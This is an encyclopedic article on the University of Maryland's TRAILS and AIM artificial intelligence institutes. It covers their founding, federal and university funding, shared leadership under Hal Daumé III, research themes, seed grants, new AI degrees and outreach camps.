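# TRAILS and the Artificial Intelligence Interdisciplinary Institute at Maryland (AIM)

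## How the two institutes were founded

The University of Maryland, College Park (UMD) has two institutes for artificial intelligence. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), founded in May 2023, is a research partnership of UMD, George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. It studies when people trust AI systems and whether that trust is justified. Two US agencies fund it, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Artificial Intelligence Interdisciplinary Institute at Maryland (AIM), founded in April 2024, belongs to UMD alone and covers AI research and teaching in every college on the campus. Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (software that handles human language), directs both institutes. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder outside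 the university, also lists both posts in its profile *Hal Daumé III*.

TRAILS and AIM have separate origins, although they share a director and much of their vocabulary. TRAILS won a national competition on terms that NSF had written in 2021. AIM began in the summer of 2023, when UMD's provost, the university's chief academic officer, asked for a plan.

### The federal competition

NSF started its National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes with seven awards in 2020 and added eleven in 2021, when the network reached 40 states and the District of Columbia by NSF's count. The programme pays teams from several organisations to work on larger and longer-term problems than an ordinary research grant allows. TRAILS belongs to the third round. NSF set the terms for that round in its October 2021 call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*. NSF and its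 partners planned to spend $140 million on about seven institutes, at $16 million to $20 million each over four or five years. The call had six themes, from cybersecurity to climate-smart farming, and the fifth was trustworthy AI.

Every proposal had to promise both foundational research, meaning theory and methods that do not depend on a particular application, and basic research with some social use in mind. Each institute also needed an external advisory board and a managing director other than the principal investigator (PI), the researcher responsible to the funder for the grant. Proposals on trustworthy AI had to combine three further subjects in one programme: what makes a system trustworthy, how to build such systems, and how to take account of the ethical and social values of the people affected. NSF stated that this requires technologists and social scientists to collaborate, so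 the mix of disciplines that UMD later advertised in TRAILS was a condition of entry.

Full proposals were due on 13 May 2022, and NSF expected to announce its choices about eleven months later. The TRAILS team therefore wrote its plan at least half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the plan reflects that timing. The award abstract, which appears in the University of Maryland College of Information's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, names two fields of application. They are information dissemination systems, such as social media platforms, and energy-intensive systems, such as autonomous ones. The abstract does not list chatbots as a field of application.

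### The award of May 2023

When NSF announced the seven winners in May 2023, TRAILS was the only one under the trustworthy AI theme. UMD had applied as lead institution and holds the award, with Daumé as lead PI. The award is $20 million, the maximum allowed. According to HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a copy of the federal award data, it is a cooperative agreement, which means the agency stays involved in the work, and it runs from 1 June 2023 to 31 May 2028. The government committed $2.25 million at the start and had committed a total of $17.2 million by September 2025. Early on, Daumé said in Technical.ly's *With NSF support, a group of tech and policy experts teamed up* that the team would look for other partners and investments to keep the institute going after the five years.

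It is unclear how much of the $20 million comes from NSF and how much from NIST. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) attributes the whole sum to NSF and lists NIST among the supporters. NSF and NIST (2023) each described the funding as a partnership between the two agencies, and the 2021 call had promised "partial support" from NIST for the theme. Neither agency gave its share when it announced the award. NIST staff are also to help TRAILS develop measures, benchmarks, test beds and certification methods for qualities such as fairness, privacy and reliability. UMD's description of this work follows the 2021 call almost word for word, so it is better evidence of what NIST had asked for than of a plan the two sides had worked out.

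The four universities are not always described as equals. The TRAILS website describes a partnership of three, with Cornell under "other participation", while the award abstract lists all four as partners. UMD announced that it would lead the institute, while George Washington University titled its announcement *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute*. There is some basis for both descriptions, since the federal agreement is with UMD but George Washington professors took charge of two of the four lines of research. By August 2026 TRAILS was describing itself as a "four-university consortium", with UMD and George Washington as co-leaders. Morgan State, a public university in Baltimore, brought experience of research with local communities, and Cornell brought expertise in human judgment. Private organisations also took part, including Arthur AI, Checkstep and FinRegLab.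 Daumé told Technical.ly that the largest technology companies already have a loud voice, and that he wanted a network of smaller firms and public bodies that AI strongly affects.

NSF stated that the mission of TRAILS is to change AI from a practice driven mainly by technological innovation to one that attends to ethics, human rights and communities whose voices the mainstream has marginalised. Its four "research thrusts" are participatory design, technical methods, how people make sense of AI, and governance. The plan also calls for ethnographers to study the institute itself and record how technical choices affect governance.

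In the University of Maryland's announcement, Daumé described the aim more exactly as matching people's trust in a system to its trustworthiness. People "overtrust" AI when they rely on it for things it cannot do, and "undertrust" it when they avoid a system that would help them. This aim differs from getting people to trust AI more, but the funders' case for the institute mixes the two. NSF introduced the theme in its call by arguing that trustworthiness will speed up the acceptance and adoption of AI, and the award abstract includes a similar warning that distrust will slow adoption. Yet a community that understands a bad system better may decide against it. The abstract allows for that outcome, since its first goal is to help communities make informed choices about adoption.

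TRAILS also calls itself the first organisation to integrate participation, technology and governance in AI. NSF and NIST, the two agencies that fund TRAILS, repeated a version of the claim, so it relies on statements from the institute and its funders.

### Values-Centered AI and the older centres

A month before the NSF award, UMD opened a much smaller centre on a closely related subject, the Values-Centered AI initiative. The University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS), which supports research groups with staff and technical services, announced it on 3 April in *Grand Challenges Grant Launches Values-Centered AI Initiative* (2023). The initiative received $700,000 in seed money from a university programme that had $30 million for research on large social problems, according to Maryland Today's *$30M in Grand Challenges Grants Awarded*. Daumé was again lead PI,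 alongside the philosopher John Horty and two scholars of information studies, Vanessa Frías-Martínez and Katie Shilton. TRAILS cannot have grown out of the work that the seed grant paid for, because the full NSF proposal was due almost a year before this centre opened.

The initiative makes the fullest argument for what both institutes later said about values. On its website, the University of Maryland group starts with failures such as sexist hiring algorithms and an arrest over a mistranslated social media post. It blames them on a habit of studying AI in isolation from its setting, which dates back to the first chess programs. Published principles for AI do not solve this problem. They largely agree on values such as transparency, fairness and privacy, but somebody still has to decide what each requires in a given case. The values also conflict, so an auditor cannot check a system for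 discrimination if it has complete privacy. Horty compares this to law, where legislators write deliberately open rules and courts interpret them. In AI, developers and companies with little connection to the people affected do the interpreting, and the group wanted to invent mechanisms that would let those people take part.

On its *Grand Challenges* page about the grant, the University of Maryland describes this combination of top-down ethics and bottom-up community knowledge as "novel in the world". This is publicity, and it is hard to reconcile with the NSF's call, which had invited similar proposals from across the country in 2021.

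When UMD launched AIM, it named four existing centres as foundations: TRAILS, the values initiative, the Center for Machine Learning and the Social Data Science Center.

### From the provost's question to AIM

In a 2024 radio interview with Federal News Network, Daumé said that AIM began in the summer of 2023, when the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked a group of faculty what a campus-wide institute unifying AI in research and education would look like. A working group spent the summer on a document describing what the institute might be and what it would require. The business site citybiz reports that Daumé himself started drafting the proposal that summer, which fits his account if he was writing for the group. The deans of all 12 colleges and schools then helped refine the plan, and on 9 April 2024 Rice and the university's president, Darryll Pines, announced AIM in a letter to the campus,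 the University of Maryland's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2024). Daumé was pleased with the speed and put the time at less than six months, which is slightly too short unless he was counting from a document finished in the autumn.

This whole account comes from the people who ran the process. The Diamondback (2024), UMD's student newspaper, reported the working group and the deans' part in it, but its source was Pines's email. The announcements do not name the group's members or any change the deans made, so it is unclear how far the colleges shaped AIM, as opposed to approving it. The university is also the only source for some of the letter's other claims, including that UMD is a "top 15 university for AI" and that it has "hundreds" of faculty members who study and teach the subject. On the same day, the university's news service put the number at "100-plus" in Maryland Today's *UMD Launches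 Institute Focused on Ethical AI Development* (2024).

Pines and Rice presented the institute as an answer to calls for responsible AI from President Biden and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore. Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Moore had signed one early in 2024. The orders may have helped the plan, but the working group had met before either was signed.

AIM's stated mission is to support research and education across disciplines that promote "responsible, ethical and trustworthy AI", and to prepare students for jobs where AI is everywhere. The wording is close to that of TRAILS, but AIM's scope is far wider. It was to coordinate new degrees, computing facilities, professorships and industry partnerships, and no funder had set it a research question or an end date.

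### Why humanists and social scientists

Daumé said on the radio that AIM would do a bit of both AI ethics and AI development. He said AI has historically been part of computer science and engineering, and that the big challenge of the next ten years is to build systems that reflect human values and promote well-being. That requires knowing what human values are and what happens to a society that adopts the technology. Humanists and social scientists, rather than computer scientists, have traditionally studied these questions, so he said everyone has to take part "as an equal player".

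Daumé's second reason concerned errors in AI, by which he meant data-driven systems, those that use past data to make decisions or to generate text and images. Because so many fields now have data, one technique can spread through all of them, along with its weakness. Programmers can prove what much traditional software will do, but they have no such assurance with data-driven systems, whose mistakes are hard to foresee. He mentioned fistfights over translation errors and people in Arkansas who lost Medicaid benefits. If these systems will never be perfect, somebody has to work out how people can use them without serious harm, and that depends on the people as much as on the code.

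This is a good argument for bringing in other disciplines but a weaker one for treating them as equals. An engineer could grant that philosophers know more about values and still want them only as advisers. The values initiative's argument includes the missing step, which is that if developers decide what "fair" means as they design a system, an adviser who arrives afterwards has little left to decide. Daumé came close to this point when he asked how he should change his own practice, and the type of system he builds, to make a good effect on people more likely.

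Speakers made much the same case at the launch event on 2 May 2024, which drew hundreds of people, according to Maryland Today's *At New AI Institute’s Celebration, a Question of ‘Who’s at the Table’* (2024). Daumé said that as a computer scientist he could not answer questions of value on his own. Pines described a young man who had trouble opening a bank account overseas because the developers of the bank's AI had not given it the data to recognise faces from some racial and ethnic groups. The Diamondback also reported a more practical argument from Daumé, that work across disciplines would give UMD a "competitive advantage" in research and that the way to stay at the cutting edge was to be in touch with organisations that have problems to solve.

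### Where each institute sits

TRAILS gets its administrative and technical support from UMIACS, as the values initiative does, and Daumé has an appointment there. AIM's administrative home is the College of Computer, Mathematical, and Natural Sciences, as a university spokesperson confirmed to The Baltimore Banner. AIM promised every discipline a place as a "full partner", but a science college under a science dean is not a neutral home, and the director is also a computer scientist. The first two associate directors came from other fields. Neda Atanasoski, the associate director for education, came from women's studies, and Sheena Erete, the associate director for research, came from information studies.

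## Shared leadership and formal connections

Daumé answers to two federal agencies for his work at TRAILS and to UMD alone for his work at AIM. The two institutes also share some staff and faculty, but AIM has no evident authority over TRAILS.

### Who runs TRAILS

TRAILS's staff directory, *People*, lists Daumé as lead PI and director. David Broniatowski, a professor of engineering management at George Washington University, is deputy director. He is also a co-PI, a researcher who shares responsibility for the grant, and leads the institute's work at the George Washington site. Virginia Byrne, who works on higher education, leads the Morgan State site, and Valerie Reyna, a professor of human development, leads the Cornell site. The remaining co-PIs are Susan Ariel Aaronson, who works on international affairs at George Washington, and two UMD professors, the computer scientist Tom Goldstein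 and Katie Shilton of the values initiative.

Byrne also has the title of co-PI, but Reyna does not, which fits Cornell's smaller part in the partnership. It is less clear what Byrne's title means, because the University of Maryland College of Information's summary of the award lists only Aaronson and Broniatowski as investigators outside UMD. Byrne may have become a co-PI after that summary, which dates from when the government had committed only $7.6 million, or TRAILS may use the term more loosely than NSF does.

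The managing director, Darren Cambridge, does much of the daily work. NSF had required every institute to have a managing director. *Managing Director* (2023), TRAILS's advertisement for the job, lists duties that include monitoring progress towards the institute's goals, keeping operations within budget, coordinating staff at all the sites, and dealing with the evaluators and advisory boards. The job also includes "delegated authority to make commitments affecting institute operations". If Cambridge's work matches the advertisement, a good deal of TRAILS can run without a decision from Daumé.

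### Who runs AIM

Daumé and his two associate directors, Neda Atanasoski for education and Sheena Erete for research, have led AIM since its launch. The UMD College of Information, where Erete is an associate professor, still lists all three as the leadership team on its page *Artificial Intelligence Interdisciplinary Institute at Maryland (AIM)*, where the latest news item is from July 2026. The list has no deputy director, so AIM has no obvious stand-in for Daumé, whereas TRAILS has Broniatowski.

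AIM also has its own staff, including Mël Coles, who manages research partnerships, events and seed funding, according to AIM's page *Mël Coles*. TRAILS has its own employees for outreach and for measuring its impact. The institutes share a director but, judging by their staff lists, not an administrative office.

Recent sources name Daumé as director of both TRAILS and AIM. GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (2026) reported that he opened the TRAILS conference at George Washington in March 2026 as the institute's director, and Maryland Today (2026) quoted him in the same role in August. The University of Maryland quoted him as director of AIM in February 2026. On his own website, which has news up to November 2026, Daumé writes that he leads TRAILS but does not mention AIM. This is weak evidence that he has left AIM, because AIM and the science college that houses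 it both still name him as AIM's director. He also lists four broadcast interviews he gave between June and September 2026 about UMD's new AI degrees, a subject AIM is responsible for.

### The 2025 sabbatical

Daumé spent part of 2025 in Paris. In June he shared a Bluesky invitation to his seminar on fairness and trustworthiness in generative AI, and the organisers described him as "currently on sabbatical" at Sorbonne University. He taught a UMD course on AI agents that autumn, so his sabbatical had probably ended by then.

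Neither institute seems to have named an acting director. When TRAILS announced new grants in July, Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI* quoted Daumé as the director of both TRAILS and AIM. Broniatowski, who would have been the natural person to take over, explained what TRAILS expected of the winning teams, but the article identified him only as deputy director.

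NSF's *Chapter VII*, part of its guide to managing awards, covers absences like this. If a PI will be "disengaged from the project" for more than three months and intends to return, the university must propose arrangements for oversight. NSF gives sabbatical leave as an example. The university should apply at least 30 days before the PI leaves, or as soon as it can, and an NSF programme officer must approve the plan in writing. If the plan is unsatisfactory, NSF may end the award.

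The rule applies to absence from the project, not from the campus. If Daumé kept directing TRAILS from Paris, UMD did not need to submit such a plan. If he did step back for more than three months, someone approved by NSF should have been responsible for the project, but NSF could have given that approval without public notice. The July article fits the first possibility better, but a quotation in a news story is weak evidence of who was running the institute week to week. Arranging cover for him at AIM was up to the university.

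### Erete, Cambridge and the shared faculty

After Daumé, Erete has the clearest role in both organizations. She directs research at AIM and belongs to the TRAILS team. In July 2025 she shared one of seven TRAILS seed grants with Hawra Rabaan and Tamara Clegg of UMD and Afiya Fredericks of Morgan State. They planned to work with young people, parents and teachers to find out how communities define AI literacy and what tools and teaching a trustworthy AI learning environment would need.

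Erete's research explains why both institutes would want her. She designs technology together with the residents of a neighbourhood, which is close to what TRAILS means by participatory design. A paper she co-wrote, listed on TRAILS's *Sheena Erete* page, deals with "extractive" research, in which academics take people's stories and time and give little back. Academics and community members analysed the data from a community-led project together and proposed that letting the community define the questions can reduce the harm. She makes a similar argument for AIM on its *Research* page, where she asks "Who's at the table?" and answers that every department on campus has something useful to bring.

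There is no allegation of a conflict of interest in Erete's grant, though it may look like one when an associate director of AIM wins money from TRAILS. TRAILS lists her AIM post in its profile of her. Her place on the TRAILS team did not set her apart from the other winners, since all 19 people whom Maryland Today named as recipients appear in the TRAILS directory, including Reyna, the Cornell site lead. This may mean that TRAILS mostly funds its own members, or that it adds people to the directory once they win. The announcement gives one selection criterion, that projects should advance the four lines of research at TRAILS, but does not identify who chose them.

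Cambridge's case is weaker evidence of a connection. He appears among AIM's "Faculty & Staff", but his entry, AIM's *Darren Cambridge*, gives only his TRAILS job. The wider list, AIM's *People*, is a directory of people across the campus who have something to do with AI. Its first fifteen names include an agricultural economist, a biologist and a physicist, and only Atanasoski among them has AIM in her title. The list also includes Wei Ai, an assistant professor of information who is on the TRAILS team. Cambridge's listing therefore shows that AIM counts him as part of the university's AI community, but not that he works for AIM or reports to anyone there.

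### Whether TRAILS is part of AIM

The university has described the relationship in different ways. In its launch announcement, it named TRAILS as one of four centres that AIM builds on, which suggests that TRAILS is a foundation for AIM rather than a subsidiary. But in the next sentence, as Maryland Today reported, it said that centres like these "will be an instrumental part of AIM", which taken alone puts TRAILS inside AIM.

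AIM's research page lists 17 research communities that UMD has "in addition to AIM", including TRAILS and the other three centres from the launch announcement. The list also includes UMIACS, which has its own director, and a health computing institute that involves another university and a hospital system, so AIM plainly does not run everything on it. *AI for Good*, on the university's AI website, presents AIM and TRAILS together as "our leading AI institutes" and does not place one under the other. The website directs outside organisations that want to work with UMD's faculty to AIM first, so AIM is a point of contact for the university's AI research, including research it does not control.

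These descriptions are publicity and were not meant to define a chain of command. The administrative arrangements are better evidence, and none of them involves AIM. TRAILS has its own federal agreement and predates AIM by almost a year. In its 2023 job advertisement, TRAILS placed itself within UMIACS, and in March 2026 UMIACS (2026) still described itself as the institute's source of administrative support.

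The science college that houses AIM announced David Jacobs as the new director of UMIACS, according to Childs (2026), in *Director's Message to UMIACS June/July 2026*. This suggests that UMIACS, which hosts TRAILS, answers to the same college as AIM. If so, a dispute between the two institutes over space or staff could go to the dean, without either institute having power over the other.

The launch announcement was still right in a looser sense. AIM exists to bring together everyone at UMD who works on AI, including the UMD members of TRAILS. They can take part in AIM as individuals, even though the four-university project is not part of it.

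### What AIM can decide for TRAILS

NSF's rules as the funder limit what anyone at UMD can change. *Award Administration* requires a university to get NSF's approval before it alters a project's objectives or scope, replaces a PI or co-PI, or changes how much time they give to the project. NSF restricts staffing changes because it makes awards partly on the strength of the people involved. Within the approved objectives and scope, it wants PIs to feel free to follow interesting leads and try more promising approaches.

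AIM therefore cannot give TRAILS a new mission or lead PI. If AIM wanted TRAILS to concentrate on AI in university teaching, for example, Daumé could steer some TRAILS work that way as long as it served the project's existing goals. Refocusing the whole project on teaching would require a formal request from UMD, which holds the award, and NSF's consent, and AIM has no formal role in that procedure.

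AIM also cannot assign tasks to Broniatowski, Byrne and Reyna, because they work for partner universities. George Washington University would have particular reason to object to decisions made through AIM, since it regards itself as co-leader of TRAILS.

AIM can still influence TRAILS indirectly. It can help hire professors who later join the TRAILS team, pay for work by UMD members that the federal grant does not cover, and refer companies that approach the university to TRAILS. Over several years, this could change what the UMD part of TRAILS is good at. It would do much less for Morgan State or Cornell, and if AIM's support grew large, the partnership could favor UMD more than it already does. These effects are inferred from what each institute is set up to do, and there is no public evidence that the partners have complained of such an imbalance.

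### One director for both

The launch announcement gives no reason for choosing the head of TRAILS to lead AIM as well, so the arrangement's advantages and drawbacks have to be inferred. The main advantage is probably coordination, since Daumé knows what both institutes fund and can send a project to the one it suits or prevent duplicate work. He had also already brought several universities and disciplines together in a successful bid, which is useful experience for bringing together 12 colleges and schools.

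The most obvious drawback is the demand on Daumé's time. Besides his work for the two institutes, he still teaches, and his website lists 11 current advisees and three active grants. NSF's interest in how many months a PI gives to a project shows that funders take this problem seriously, although nothing suggests that he has fallen short of his commitment to TRAILS.

If Daumé left UMD, both institutes would lose their director. TRAILS looks better prepared for this because it has a deputy director, a managing director and three site leads, though NSF would have to approve a new lead PI. AIM could replace him without federal approval, but it has no deputy ready to step in. His sabbatical is weak evidence of how either institute would run without him, because he apparently kept both titles and may have kept doing both jobs.

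The two posts could also give Daumé conflicting interests. As director of AIM, he should want a donor's money to go where it most helps UMD, but as director of TRAILS he has three other universities to consider. This may become pressing as TRAILS's federal award nears its end in May 2028. Daumé has said he wants TRAILS to outlast the grant, and he might look to AIM for help. As AIM's director, he would then have to consider UMD's interests in deciding on a request he had made for all four universities.

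## How research and teaching are divided

TRAILS organises its research by the kinds of work it thinks trustworthy AI requires, such as designing algorithms or studying government policy, while AIM organises its research by subject, such as disability or farming. A TRAILS project therefore has to relate to trust in AI, but an AIM project can apply AI to almost anything. In teaching, AIM helps create degrees and courses for UMD students, and TRAILS concentrates on school pupils, teachers and the public.

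### The four thrusts at TRAILS

Katie Shilton leads participatory design, which involves the people AI affects in its creation and use, especially groups that developers have overlooked. Tom Goldstein leads methods and metrics, the search for algorithms and measurements that reflect those people's interests and help them understand how a system behaves. David Broniatowski leads sense-making, which examines how people interpret AI and when its reliability or fairness leads them to trust it appropriately. Susan Ariel Aaronson leads participatory governance, which examines how policymakers in the US and abroad can encourage accountability and wider participation. According to TRAILS, the plan is for Morgan State to work across all four areas on community projects about AI and education.

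In TRAILS's *What is Participatory Design in AI?*, Shilton argues for starting with design because developers can control whether AI deserves trust, though nobody can control whether people trust it. In *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton analysed 95 participatory AI projects from around the world to connect their methods with trust. In March 2026 they won a TRAILS award to create measures of success for such projects, which suggests the field still has no agreed way to tell whether participation has worked.

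Projects funded by TRAILS illustrate the other thrusts. One is a tool that lets outsiders test a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for properties that matter in their own setting (TRAILS, 2025). TRAILS also funded Zoe Szajnfarber of George Washington University, who compares AI governance with safety rules in older industries. Those industries assign different risks to different levels and actors, whereas many AI frameworks cover only the model or its data.

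In sense-making, Broniatowski and Cornell's Valerie Reyna are studying why people react differently to the same AI failure. They will use reports from the AI Incident Database to test whether explanations suited to a person's worldview restore trust better than technical detail alone. The results will need careful use, because a well-chosen explanation could restore trust in a system that nobody has repaired, creating the overtrust that TRAILS set out to reduce.

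### AIM's four areas

In its AIM's *Research Seed Award Program* call for 2026, the institute defined its areas as follows:

- **Accessibility** covers disability, ageing, neurodiversity and mental health.
- **Learning** covers education, workforce development, training within organisations and cognitive enhancement.
- **Sustainability** covers climate, food security, agriculture and aquaculture.
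- **Justice**, which AIM sometimes calls social justice, covers race, gender, digital inequality, policy and power.

AIM also accepts proposals outside these priorities. It has funded AI for designing food packaging, translating classical Chinese and teaching bowing to string players.

AIM's areas and TRAILS's thrusts overlap most often in justice and learning. Research on fairness can count as justice at AIM and as methods or governance at TRAILS, and Morgan State's education projects would fit AIM's learning area if they came from UMD. AIM's sustainability area has no obvious counterpart among the TRAILS thrusts.

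### The seed grants

Both institutes award seed grants, small sums meant to start a project and help it win larger outside funding.

| Institute | Date | Grants | Total | Size of each | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAILS | January 2024 | 8 | About $1.5 million | About $190,000 on average | Researchers at the partner universities |
| TRAILS | September 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | $115,000–$150,000 | Researchers at the partner universities |
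| TRAILS | July 2025 | 7 | Just over $750,000 | $50,000–$150,000 | Researchers at the partner universities |
| TRAILS | August 2026 | 5 | Just over $515,000 | $40,000–$160,000 | Researchers at the partner universities |
| AIM | May 2025 | 22 | About $1.5 million, including matching funds | Up to $300,000 | UMD faculty, postdocs and students |
| AIM | June 2026 | 11 | Not announced | $5,000–$75,000 | UMD faculty affiliated with AIM |

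TRAILS announced its winners without publishing full eligibility rules, so its entries in the last column are based on who won. Its average grant fell from about $190,000 in the first round to about $103,000 in the fourth. Part of the money may have moved to outreach, since TRAILS also made 11 smaller awards for training in March 2026, worth up to $275,000 in total.

AIM's first round of seed grants made 22 awards. According to UMD Department of Computer Science's *AIM Seed Grants Support 22 AI Research Projects*, 11 went to collaborative teams, five to individual professors, and five to students or postdocs. The remaining award brought Lee Tiedrich, a scholar of AI policy, to UMD for a year. Individual professors could receive at most $20,000 each, and students and postdocs at most $5,000 each, so those ten awards totaled no more than $125,000. Nearly all of the $1.5 million in funding therefore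 went to the teams and the residency. Some of the $1.5 million came from the winners' own departments and colleges.

In 2026 AIM's seed award program had two tracks. Track A paid $25,000 to $75,000 to teams with at least two lead researchers from different disciplines, and Track B paid $5,000 to $20,000 to one professor. Students could no longer lead a project. Applicants first sent a two-page letter to a multidisciplinary committee, which expected to invite 25–30% of them to submit a full proposal, according to AIM's *Research Seed Award Program FAQ*. AIM stopped requiring matching funds but still viewed departmental support favourably.

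AIM would have spent only $825,000 in 2026 even if all 11 winners had received the maximum. The 2025 total includes matching funds, so the two years are not strictly comparable, but AIM had clearly moved to smaller grants.

Judging by its 2026 rules, AIM also seems to have barred winners from the previous cycle. Shilton still appears in both years, possibly because AIM didn't count her 2025 award, which was for Tiedrich's residency, as a research grant.

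### How local governments apply AI principles

TRAILS awarded one of its August 2026 grants to Joseph Dunne of George Washington and to Shilton and Jwan Khisro of UMD to study how local governments turn broad principles for AI into everyday practice. The values initiative had argued that someone must decide what a word like "fairness" requires in each case. In a county office, this is often an official who is buying a system or running a service.

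The team plans case studies in Maryland and Washington, D.C., to examine how officials define trustworthy AI, involve the public in decisions about using it, and handle problems of accountability. The researchers then intend to write practical guidance for cities and counties across the country. They had no findings to report when TRAILS announced the grant.

Case studies suit the question because written policies may not show how an official settles a hard case. They are a narrower basis for national advice, because Maryland and Washington are close to the federal government and several universities that study AI. A remote county with one technology officer may face different choices.

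### Human-like errors in language models

AIM's example from 2026 is more technical. The linguist Naomi Feldman and the computer scientists Rachel Rudinger and Sarah Wiegreffe are studying errors in language models similar to anchoring, people's tendency to let an unrelated number they have just seen influence their estimate of a quantity. They are asking whether these errors share a cause with social biases, such as judging a job applicant by race or gender.

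The team has already found that language models show many of the same irrational tendencies as people, according to UMD Department of Computer Science's *CS Researchers Receive AIM Seed Grant to Study the Roots of AI Bias*. Feldman's group works on human reasoning, and her doctoral student Hillary Owusu began looking at the problem for a class project. Owusu then found connections with work by Rudinger and another doctoral student, Shramay Palta. The grant of just under $120,000 supports both students for a year. AIM provides half the money, and the researchers' departments and other units provide the rest.

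The researchers next plan to build a larger set of tests and study the models' internal workings. Wiegreffe works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a model produce a given behaviour. The team wants to find the parts that respond to irrelevant context or to a person's race or gender, and disable them without making the model worse at other tasks. This requires access to the models' internals, so the team runs open models on UMIACS computers.

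The early finding does not settle the main question, because a model could be prone to anchoring for one reason and to racial bias for another. A stronger test would be to disable the parts of the model that respond to a stray number and see whether an applicant's race also has less effect on its output. Wiegreffe has pointed out that context influences models inconsistently, so a fix that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. Researchers would also need to check any result on commercial systems, whose owners give them less access. The team hopes to use its results in a larger proposal to NSF.

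### The teaching project and the $4.5 million grant

In 2025 Broniatowski said that a TRAILS seed project, which adapted AI tools for improving teaching, had led to a series of grants, ending with $4.5 million from the Gates Foundation and Walton Family Foundation. He placed the project in the first round of seed funding, in the fall of 2024, but Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech* reported it in the second round. Its members were Jing Liu and Wei Ai of UMD and Martha James, Victoria Van Tassell, Valerie Riggs and Naja Mack of Morgan State.

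The seed project extended existing tools for core subjects, such as reading and maths, to music, visual arts and physical education. The foundations' grant is for maths. Liu's team is recording 300 teachers of fourth to eighth graders around the country over three years to build an open dataset for training educational AI, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers to Build AI Database to Improve Math Learning Outcomes* (2025).

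The foundations' grant became public in March 2025, about six months after the TRAILS award. The team also won $1.5 million from NSF for work on lesson planning around the time of the TRAILS grant, according to UMD College of Education's *UMD Researchers Build AI Database to Improve Math Learning Outcomes*. Maryland Today's *AI Goes to School for Math Instruction Study* attributes the project's initial support to UMD's Grand Challenges programme, which also paid for the values initiative. TRAILS may have strengthened an already strong team, but the maths work began before the TRAILS grant and had richer backers, so the example is poor evidence that $150,000 or less from TRAILS produced $4.5 million.

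### Two new degrees

In June 2026 UMD announced two bachelor's degrees developed with AIM. Students could start the Bachelor of Arts in human-centered AI that fall. The Bachelor of Science in AI, subtitled "computational structures for AI systems", is due to start in fall 2027 (Maryland Today, 2026).

The arts degree belongs to the philosophy department and accepts students with no technical background. The University of Maryland (2026) described the curriculum in a proposal to the state's higher education commission. The degree requires 120 credits, including 18 in programming, formal methods, AI and machine learning, and nine in ethics and social questions, with courses such as "Gender, Race and Computing". Students also complete a final project and choose one of seven specialisations, which range from the arts to law and policy. The university expected about 250 full-time students in the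 first year and 50 to 70 graduates a year once the programme was established.

The computer science department offers the science degree, which is for students who want to build AI systems. The major requires 66 to 69 credits and includes calculus, linear algebra, algorithms and data science. Students can specialise in generative AI, AI algorithms, accessibility, or AI and society, or choose a general course. They must also take "AI & Ethics" and "Designing Fair Systems", which the arts degree also requires. In its proposal for the science degree, the University of Maryland (2026) pointed out that its existing computer science major requires no course on ethics or society. It expected 500 to 700 of its roughly 4,000 computer science students to enrol in the new programme.

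AIM has a say in both degrees but does not control either. A philosophy professor directs the arts degree, and AIM is represented on its steering committee. The science degree's director must be a tenured computer scientist with a joint appointment in AIM. The departments provide most of the teaching, so AIM's influence will depend on how closely they work with it.

Lisa Meeden, a computer scientist at Swarthmore College, told The Banner that students would do better to major in computer science and take some AI classes. She worried that AI majors are too narrow and teach the latest tools instead of the theory beneath them. Her objection applies only partly to UMD's science degree, which requires much of that theory. It applies more to the arts degree, which requires six technical classes. But UMD designed the arts degree for people who will judge, regulate or help design AI, and many of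 them will not need to build a model from scratch.

### AIM's course grants

AIM also pays professors to create individual courses, which could reach students who would never choose an AI major. It made seven grants in May 2025 and 16 in May 2026. The 2026 grants went to classes in 10 colleges and schools, according to Maryland Today's *Artificial Intelligence* page. AIM opened the programme in December 2024 with a limit of $25,000 per course and asked for classes that introduce AI into existing majors or minors, according to Maryland Today's *AIM Seed Award Program to Support AI-Related Research and Course Development*. The 2025 courses covered AI in fields including art, public health, information science and psychology, according to the UMD College of Information.

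New AI classes inside existing majors, such as art or public health, may do more than the two AI majors to spread AI teaching across the campus, because they reach students in the fields they already study. The two AI majors together expect about 750 full-time students in their first years, and most of those in the science degree will come from computer science.

AIM's other teaching plans include certificates and a general course called AI4ALL, which is meant to teach AI literacy and critical thinking. AIM also offers students AI training from Google to help them prepare for careers.

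### Training at TRAILS

TRAILS started a summer academy for high school students. In 2024, 26 students attended a two-week camp at UMD on AI and programming, which TRAILS ran with the university's Iribe Initiative for Inclusion and Diversity in Computing, according to the UMD Department of Computer Science's *TRAILS AI Summer Academy Empowers Future AI Innovators*. By 2026 the programme, now called the TRAILS AI Camp, lasted three weeks, with the first week online. Students worked on team projects about the ethics of AI, visited companies and learned from faculty at three of the partner universities. The camp cost $600, according to the University of Maryland's *TRAILS AI Camp* page.

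George Washington ran a TRAILS camp on the same dates, with 20 places and lessons on using Python and AI for problems in energy, transport and business. Morgan State held a free five-day camp in June for 14- to 18-year-olds from the Baltimore area, according to TRAILS's *AI & Analytics Camp at Morgan State University*. The institute aims to reach people whom AI developers have overlooked, and the free camp fits that aim better than the one at UMD, where the fee could keep some families away.

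The March 2026 training awards, worth up to $25,000 each, funded projects for a wider audience. Winners planned to teach librarians about AI-driven search, help families use AI to advocate for children in special education, and write lessons with social studies teachers on judging AI-generated text. Another team planned a public game show in which people compare their strengths with a machine's. Judging by the list in the UMD Department of Computer Science's *TRAILS Announces 11 Broader Impact Awards*, Morgan State researchers lead five of the 11 projects and share the lead of a sixth with UMD, whose researchers lead three others. Morgan State is therefore central to the institute's teaching, although it leads none of the TRAILS thrusts.

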